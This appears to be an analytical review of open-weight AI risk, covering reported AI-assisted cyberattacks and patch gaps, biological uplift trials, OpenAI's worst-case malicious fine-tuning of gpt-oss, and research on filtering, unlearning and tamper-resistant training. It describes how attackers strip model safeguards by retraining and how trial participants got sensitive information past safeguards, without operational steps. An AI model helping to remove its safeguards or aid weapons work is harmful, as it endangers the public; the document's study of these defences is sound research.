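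Suppose, for illustration, that criminals had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and that investigators had a one in ten chance of publicly tracing each attack to the model. The chance that they would trace none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the criminals had used a closed model, and its provider's logs raised the chance of tracing each attack to one in two, the chance of tracing none would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. A lack of publicly traced attacks is therefore much weaker evidence that criminals have not used an open model than that they have not used a closed one.

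A quiet September also doesn't establish Lambert's claim about April. GLM-5.3 arrived after Glasswing's participants had spent months looking for flaws and Anthropic's announcement had warned everyone else. Had Mythos been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had prepared in this way. September could have been quiet because Mythos was never very dangerous, or because it was dangerous and defenders' head start worked.

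Another reason the prediction that Lambert attributes to his opponents is hard to test is that it has no deadline, and nobody said how much damage would count as crippling. Someone who made it could say in October that the harm was still coming, and Lambert could say after a serious attack that it wasn't serious enough.

### What Lambert withdrew and what he kept

Within three weeks the news had changed enough for Lambert to ask in public whether he had been wrong. He and Florian Brand discussed it on 25 October in a podcast, Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. They also asked why cybersecurity experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts. Five days later came a fuller answer from Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

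Critics had told him that safety researchers never predicted a true disaster, so he went back to what people had written or said in April. He quoted three examples:

- Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.
- Anthropic wrote on 7 April that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe".
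- The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on 9 April that Mythos would give attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, and that "It would be chaos."

Lambert considered the first two exaggerated and the third more reasonable. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected only the people who run large digital products, though that could change.

Wiblin's words show that a prominent person concerned about AI risk had spoken of disaster, but they fit the prediction of 6 October only loosely. He was talking about criminals getting Mythos itself, at a time when hardly anyone had fixed any vulnerabilities. Anthropic described a possibility. None of the three said that the open models of autumn 2026 would cripple infrastructure. Lambert replies that a warning should be judged by how people hear it, whatever its exact words. He thought this language had persuaded the public, and above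 all the US government, that Mythos was a weapon. His complaint about the communication is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the three made the prediction he wanted to test.

He mainly withdrew the word "fine". He wrote that he should have defined it more precisely and given more credit to the safety researchers who had described a new period of instability. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He thought people who already expected AI to cause turbulence might still call that fine, but that to anyone else the word would understate the change.

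He still stood by most of the rest of what he had written, though he was "nervous about it" and pointed out that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He continued to believe that people are good at muddling through and fixing urgent problems, and that open models help to balance attack and defence. He also distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder to keep their users safe and public infrastructure actually failing, two outcomes that the argument had tended to conflate. By the end of October he saw plenty of evidence of the first.

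### What happened in the autumn

The events that made Lambert reconsider were mostly disclosures of vulnerabilities. In October, researchers and companies announced so many critical ones, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service for storing and developing code, that people began calling the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now finding and fixing flaws.

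A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and told others about it, not that anyone was attacked. The finder may have used a closed model, as Glasswing's participants did, an open one, or no AI at all. The surge in disclosures is strong evidence that people now find flaws faster, but poor evidence about open weights. If defenders found most of the flaws, some of the surge may be good news, though each disclosure still gives attackers something to exploit until users install the fix.

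At the end of October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal said that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. By his account, the theft has little to do with open weights. Lambert also warned against concluding much from it, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could help.

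On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued the first official statement to mention open models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

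The notice is the best evidence so far that open models have contributed to real attacks, and the rise began just after Z.AI published GLM-5.3. But the agency named two routes, and one of them, resold access, can lead to a closed model. The notice doesn't show what share of the attacks came through each route. It also describes something close to the acceleration that Lambert said an open-weight Mythos would have caused. Someone could accept that description and still want dangerous weights withheld, because many more attacks of a familiar kind can do a great deal of damage, and hospitals and small firms often don't follow good security practice.

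On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). Because it concerns infrastructure, this is the autumn report most relevant to the prediction Lambert attributed to his opponents, and it comes closer to their fears than anything known on 6 October. But attackers can target a power company without crippling it, and they can run an AI-enabled campaign with a closed model as easily as with an open one.

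### The time between a repair and its installation

The surge in disclosures makes patching times important. When a software maker releases a patch, anyone who studies it can learn where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install it. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap. Attackers used to need time and expertise to write an exploit during the gap, but models such as Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 reduce how much of each they need. ExploitBench imitates this situation fairly closely, because it gives the model both the vulnerable program and its patch.

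Users are exposed for roughly the time a patch takes to reach them minus the time an attacker needs to write an exploit, or not at all if the patch arrives first. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median of 19 days between a patch and its release for the Firefox flaws it studied. Firefox is close to the best case, since it downloads patches automatically and users only have to restart it. Businesses typically take many weeks or months to patch their software. The table below uses three invented figures: a slow business takes 90 days to patch, and an attacker's time falls from 21 days to 2.

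| Software | Days to repair | Days exposed, slow attacker | Days exposed, fast attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Slow business software | 90 | 69 | 88 |

When attackers write exploits faster, Firefox users lose the protection they had. The business was already exposed for most of the period, so the number of attackers who can write an exploit at all may matter more to it than how fast they write one. An open-weight model could increase that number, particularly among people who would fear detection by a closed provider.

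Epoch AI studied the patch gap with GLM-5.3 itself. According to Lambert, its researchers used the model to create a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer if the user merely visited it. The study links a serious ability directly to an open model, which none of the autumn's attack reports does. But the exploit came from researchers and harmed nobody, and Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to set up the site and get people to visit it. The study also doesn't show that attackers need open weights for this, since Mythos Preview could write browser exploits too.

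Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Early access through Glasswing reduces the number of old flaws once, while faster updates help with every new flaw, whichever model the attacker has.

### What would settle the question

Most of these reports omit which model the attackers used. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's files, as happened with the hacker who broke into 14 companies, and these can show which models the attacker used. If the companies and agencies that respond to attacks recorded this each time and published the totals, including the cases they couldn't determine, outsiders could see roughly what share of AI-assisted attacks involved open models.

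Even if investigators could trace every attack to the model used, they would not know the marginal risk of releasing an open model. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a year with closed models, and after a capable open model is released, investigators trace 40 attacks to it. Those 40 could be additional attacks, or they could be attacks that criminals would otherwise have carried out with closed models.

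| Attacks a year | Before release | After, if attackers switch | After, if new attackers join |
|---|---|---|---|
| With closed models | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| With open models | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 140 |

The release has added 40 attacks if they come from new attackers, but none if existing attackers switched from closed models, in which case providers can no longer see those 40. To tell which happened, researchers would need figures on closed-model misuse over the same period, and the providers hold most of them. A fall in closed-model misuse as open models improved would suggest switching, unless the providers had become better at blocking attackers. The figures would have to include misuse through the resold access that the UK agency mentions, even though the provider may not know who the real user is.

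Data on repair times would help to test Lambert's claim about April. Fasano and colleagues report how many vulnerabilities Glasswing's participants found, but the test depends on how many of the repairs users had installed by the end of August. If users had installed most of them, attackers with an open-weight Mythos in April would have faced much more vulnerable software than attackers with GLM-5.3 did, and the calm in September is weak evidence of what would have happened. If most of the flaws were still open when Z.AI published its weights, attackers had much the same opportunities as in April, and the lack of a known catastrophe in the following months would support Lambert's claim.

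## Evidence on biological weapons

Biological attacks are rare, so people who disagree about biological risk argue mostly from experiments and from tests of models. Forecasts about hacking are easier to check, because hackers attack companies every day and researchers can compare forecasts with events within months. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and manual skill as well as knowledge, and a language model supplies only the knowledge. But one successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people.

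### What a few quiet years can show

Suppose one researcher thinks that open-weight models create a 1 per cent annual chance of a catastrophe the size of Covid-19, and another puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. Using Greenblatt's figure of 30 million deaths, the first expects an average of 300,000 deaths a year and the second 30,000. Suppose three years then pass without a catastrophe.

- If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the chance of three quiet years is 0.99³, or 97.0 per cent.
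- If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 0.999³, or 99.7 per cent.

Someone who started out thinking the two estimates were equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 0.970 / (0.970 + 0.997), or 49.3 per cent. The lower estimate would become twice as likely as the higher only after 77 quiet years. The fact that nobody has caused a pandemic with a published model is therefore almost no help to supporters of open release. For the same reason, opponents who greatly exaggerate the risk can go on doing so for decades without events proving them wrong.

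Suspicious or failed attempts should be more common than successful ones, so researchers could learn more from them. Providers of closed models can see some of these attempts. In September 2026, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and said it had blocked them. Such research can be innocent, so the number of cases is not a count of would-be attackers. If the scientists had used downloaded models, the developer would not have known about them.

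### The first uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers usually give one group a model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and ask both to do a task that stands in for part of an attack.

Two early trials appeared in January 2024. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 15 groups of three to play attackers and write plans. Their employer, the research institute RAND, summarised the result as no measurable change in the risk of an attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. It found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

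Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either finding as conclusive, given the limitations of both studies. The studies are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since surpassed GPT-4. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, came to the opposite conclusion, that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The paper argued from examples of the models' advice, which show what a model can offer but not how many people could act on it.

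### On a computer and in a laboratory

Two larger trials, both published in February 2026, gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people biology problems to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on trials had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The five tasks in Hong and Kleinman's trial modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, and the main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks.

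| | Computer trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Leading models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 4 of 77 finished with models (5.2%), 5 of 76 without (6.6%) |

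In the computer trial, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4.16, and most answers were wrong with or without a model. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so people who learn to use them better may gain more.

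In the laboratory, models made no significant difference to how many people finished, even though their providers had switched off the filters that block dangerous answers. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest on one task, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, though chance could still explain the gap. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

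The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Both trials deliberately recruited novices.

### How much the laboratory trial rules out

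So few people finished the laboratory tasks that the main result is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish and 40 per cent of the group with models. At the actual success rate, they calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

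Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with models slightly reducing success, having no effect, or increasing it substantially, but probably not with the fourfold difference in the computer trial. The researchers warn against using their own trial to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

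The participants' lack of manual skill may explain less of the low success rate than it first seemed to. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of materials that people could work out on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task. The researchers' paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41 per cent), rather than 12 in 56 (21 per cent).

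The reanalysis traced much of the trouble to bad advice from the models, and found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. In October, SecureBio scientists, including Mak, had argued that inexperience is a weak defence. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The reanalysis gives this view some support, but doesn't show that novices with a newer model would succeed. People who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the manual work too, and 17 of the 29 who chose the right ones did not finish.

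Both trials are now more than a year behind the models they were meant to inform people about. Open-weight models had caught up with Claude Opus 4 in general ability before the laboratory trial ended. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with any of them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A trial with ordinary users can also understate the danger of an open-weight model because attackers can retrain it. Developers had mostly reported how often their finished models refused harmful requests, which is little help in judging a copy whose refusals someone has removed. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

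In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused and were as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding mistakes in experimental procedures, and the stages of an attack. OpenAI and SecureBio together ran four more tests.

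The closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, with its refusals removed. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Retrained gpt-oss in biology |
|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| o3, SecureBio's tests | About equal on average |
| Open-weight models, OpenAI's tests | Generally the most capable, though sometimes within the margin of error |
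| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, SecureBio's tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Human experts, finding mistakes in procedures | Worse |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the decision to publish by addressing two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the threshold at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's best training methods had not raised the model that far. OpenAI had also placed o3, which was generally at least as capable, below that threshold. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

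The answer to the second question is less reassuring for the retrained version of gpt-oss, which was generally ahead of the other open models. But Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those other models, and an attacker could. They therefore thought their comparison underestimated how dangerous the existing models were, which supports OpenAI's judgment that gpt-oss added little to the danger.

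The first answer is less secure because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and simple tools, and most of their tests were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack. An attacker can also return to the same weights years later with better methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysis of what malicious fine-tuning could do to open-weight models, but says that nobody has a clear way to estimate the worst case rigorously. OpenAI's test is best read as showing what a well-equipped team achieved in a serious attempt, not the most an attacker could achieve.

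Another criticism is that comparing each release with existing open models lets the baseline rise over time, as in the earlier example of five releases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question addresses absolute risk, because its threshold stays fixed as other open models improve. Wallace and colleagues also expected that even small open models might eventually reach that threshold. OpenAI had already treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology a month before it published gpt-oss.

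### Later open-weight releases

Worst-case testing has not clearly become normal practice. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues were still recommending it as a necessary step before releasing weights. Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) the same month, alongside its first open-weight model. The report's long section on biological weapons describes no test of a maliciously retrained Beam.

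Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. This standard is close to OpenAI's second question but leaves out the first. Beam scored 61 per cent on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. All 13 beat the human expert reference score of 31 per cent. A model can therefore score very well on such a test and still receive the lowest level of concern if its competitors do about as well. But high scores don't mean that a model can help someone make a weapon, and Turner (2026) emphasises in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that these tests are far from an estimate of real-world risk.

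The company also ran a small trial. Twenty people without scientific degrees had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

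That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The trial had no group without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure the uplift from either. It was also very small. If one novice in 20 could produce a useful plan with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The person who scored 56 may matter more than the nine others in the group, since one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

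### Evidence that could change minds

A larger laboratory trial with current models could change the views of both safety and capabilities researchers. It should include people with some biological training, and a version of the new model that experts have retrained as an attacker might. All participants would work on harmless stand-in tasks. One group could use only the internet, another could use existing open-weight models, and a third could use the new model. The difference between the first and third groups would show the new model's total effect, and the difference between the second and third would show what its release adds.

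Safety researchers would have reason to lower their estimates of the danger if the new model made little difference to trained people or novices. If it helped much more than existing open models, capabilities researchers could no longer say that the release added nothing. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful, so both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a large effect.

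Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 6.6 per cent of people finish with the internet alone, as in 2025, and that models double this to 13.2 per cent. Researchers would then need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a standard two-sided test of proportions at the 5 per cent level. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, two groups of 320 would cost about $8 million and three groups about $12 million, which leading AI companies could easily afford. Time is a bigger problem, since the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, and open-weight models can catch up with a closed model in less time.

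Researchers can safely publish a trial's design, the models used, the number of participants and the overall success rates, but not the model's most useful answers, the exact steps at which it helped, or a retrained copy. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline and kept the retrained models private. Reflection AI's outside experts left several key items out of their scoring guide in case the guide helped an attacker. Active Site asked experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to approve its paper before publication.

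Under these precautions, researchers can publish most of what happened if a model gives people no useful help, and sceptics can check it. But if the model helps a great deal, the details that would convince a sceptical capabilities researcher would also help an attacker, so only vetted reviewers can see them.

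## Whether a model can be made safe before its weights are released

A worst-case test shows how dangerous a model could become after release. Some researchers are trying to reduce that danger by building models that stay harmless even when an attacker retrains them. If they succeed, openness and safety will conflict much less. A developer could publish a model that helps clinics and small companies but is of little use for making a weapon. The case for withholding weights would lose one of its five premises, that downloaders can change a model's safeguards. The lack of monitoring and recall would also matter less, because the model would have fewer dangerous capabilities to misuse.

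Ordinary refusals don't make a model safe to release, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with little effort. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, argues that refusals and input filters only suppress what a model knows. Researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, or to remove it so thoroughly that retraining doesn't easily restore it.

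### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text. A developer that doesn't want the model to know about a subject can remove documents about it before pretraining begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the blog post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026; first version August 2025) tested this on a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3.

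The researchers built the filter from a list of technical terms found in 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and were kept. The strict filter removed all the others, including many harmless ones. A milder filter used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

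The filtered models scored no better than chance on one of two versions of a test about the removed subject. Outside biology, they did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and language. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

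That is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but it doesn't make an attack expensive. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text the models were first trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might cost tens of dollars and take a few minutes.

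An attacker may find it harder to get suitable text than to pay for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Assembling a dangerous one would also take expertise, but nobody yet knows how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The filter became more effective as model size increased, and for their largest models, learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power as it would have without the filter.

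### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using that information when a user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it relates to a forbidden subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstracts.

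In 2025 they thought this weakness mattered little, because an attacker who could find the right document could read it themselves. O'Brien (2026) abandoned that argument the following autumn in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. O'Brien knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right papers may still want a model to plan the work, spot mistakes and keep working.

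O'Brien also worried that the 2025 paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies were now treating filtering as a complete solution. Some of the publicity did overstate the results. Retraining had improved the filtered models' scores, but Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

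O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale. They measured how much training it takes to teach a model the missing subject, whereas O'Brien also worries about what a more capable model can work out from material in its prompt. A reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a clever enough model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry. Developers could then prevent this only by removing those subjects too, or by making the model worse at reasoning.

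### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills with ordinary uses

Dangerous biological knowledge consists largely of specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, so it is harder to filter out. Moonshot AI reported a test of filtering for hacking in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot responded when it noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

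Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. For each flaw, the model had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
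| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the security material prevented only about a sixth of the new model's improvement over K3. The model gained 47.7 percentage points, and would have gained 57.2 if the material had been kept. The simplest explanation is that most of the skill came from learning to program better, since someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it has much of what they need to break it.

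Another explanation is that the cuts came too late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's result is good evidence that late removal is not enough to keep hacking skills out of a model, but it doesn't show how much a developer could achieve by filtering from the start. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, because attackers and defenders use such similar skills.

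A cut of 9.5 points could matter more in a long attack. Suppose an attack requires five such tasks in a row, and that success at one doesn't affect the next. The version without the cuts would complete all five about 61 per cent of the time (0.905⁵), and the released version about 35 per cent (0.81⁵). But AISI found on its simulated networks that the released model is still very good at long attacks.

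*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weaker goal than making the model harmless. The company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this principle, the permitted level of danger rises every time a company releases a better closed model, as it also does when developers judge each release by the risk it adds. Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews, which would be a reason to leave some hacking ability in the model.

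O'Brien thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", since headlines said it had curbed the model's hacking ability while Moonshot's own figures showed a weak effect. However, those figures are public only because Moonshot published them. Maier calls the comparison with and without the cuts rare and worth having, and suggests asking other developers for the same kind of comparison.

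### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge from a model. It would suit developers better than filtering because they could apply it to a finished model without repeating an expensive pretraining run. Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard survive retraining. For example, a developer can simulate attacks during training and keep adjusting the model until the attacks stop working.

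Defences against hostile retraining don't yet work well enough. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose a defence often find that it withstands retraining on thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. The more durable defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason defences fail is that training against a few kinds of attack doesn't prepare the model for others. Casper and colleagues also suspect that training after pretraining may never be able to remove some knowledge deeply.

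Starting earlier may help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better. At intervals, they reversed this adjustment for medical text, so that the model predicted it worse. Retraining a 1-billion-parameter model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

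Even if filtering becomes 20 times as expensive to undo, the cost can still be small. For example, an attack that would have cost $50 would then cost $1,000. That might deter a casual user, but OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. The increase would matter more if dangerous text is scarce, because the attacker would need 20 times as much of it.

### Sixteen open problems

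Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups. The first three groups concern preventing and testing for harmful changes to a model. The last two concern how developers release models and how outsiders can follow what happens to them.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter in many languages and for images; when harmless data teaches dangerous abilities |
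| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Unlearning that survives retraining; giving models false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information in a prompt |
| Tests of tampering | Standard test suites; which changes to include in a worst-case test; finding the attacks and defences that matter without trying them all; testing thousands of models |
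| Staged release | Protecting the part of a model that the developer keeps; making such models fast enough; tying models to certain hardware or encrypting them |
| Provenance | Watermarks that survive changes to a model; tracing which model another came from; proving how a developer trained a model |

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may not make a model safe, because language models can draw general conclusions from scattered pieces of information. A model could learn something dangerous from a set of documents that are each harmless. Removing one subject could also make the model worse at another that seems unrelated. Researchers have no theory that predicts either effect, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

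Staged release would let a developer learn how people use a model before giving up control of it. One method is to put most of the model on users' computers and keep a few layers on the developer's servers, so that users cannot run the model without the developer. The developer could publish the remaining layers once it was satisfied. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, particularly if those layers are small, and constantly passing data between the user's computer and the server slows the model down. A simpler method is to offer the whole model through the developer's own service first. On Lambert's podcast, Brand said that developers increasingly keep exclusive access to a new model for a few weeks before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. They may do so mainly for commercial reasons, but the delay gives outsiders a chance to test the model while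 the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

Proof of training bears most directly on whether developers can trust one another. A developer could use cryptography to prove to rivals that it had left certain data out of training, without revealing the rest. At present, producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data would take far too much computing power. The methods also work better for simple claims, such as whether a document was in the data, than for complicated safety procedures.

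Developers have reported little work on most of these problems. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. Developers reported selecting training data for safety for six of the families, and testing for tampering for one, gpt-oss. They did not mention tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance for any of the ten. They may have done some of this work without reporting it, but Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do it, because the research is risky and any resulting safeguard will resist only limited tampering.

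### A test for both groups

A successful safeguard would have to work in a model near the frontier, against attackers who can do more than retrain it. A convincing test could run as follows:

1. The developer trains two versions of the model that differ only in the safeguard.
2. An outside team receives the weights of the protected version and a budget for computing, data and expert time, fixed in advance. It may retrain the model, give it documents and connect it to other software.
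3. The team measures how much the altered model helps with harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, compared with existing open models.
4. Other testers compare the two original versions on ordinary work.

The safeguard would pass if the altered model gave attackers no significant extra help and the protected version did nearly as well as the unprotected version on ordinary work.

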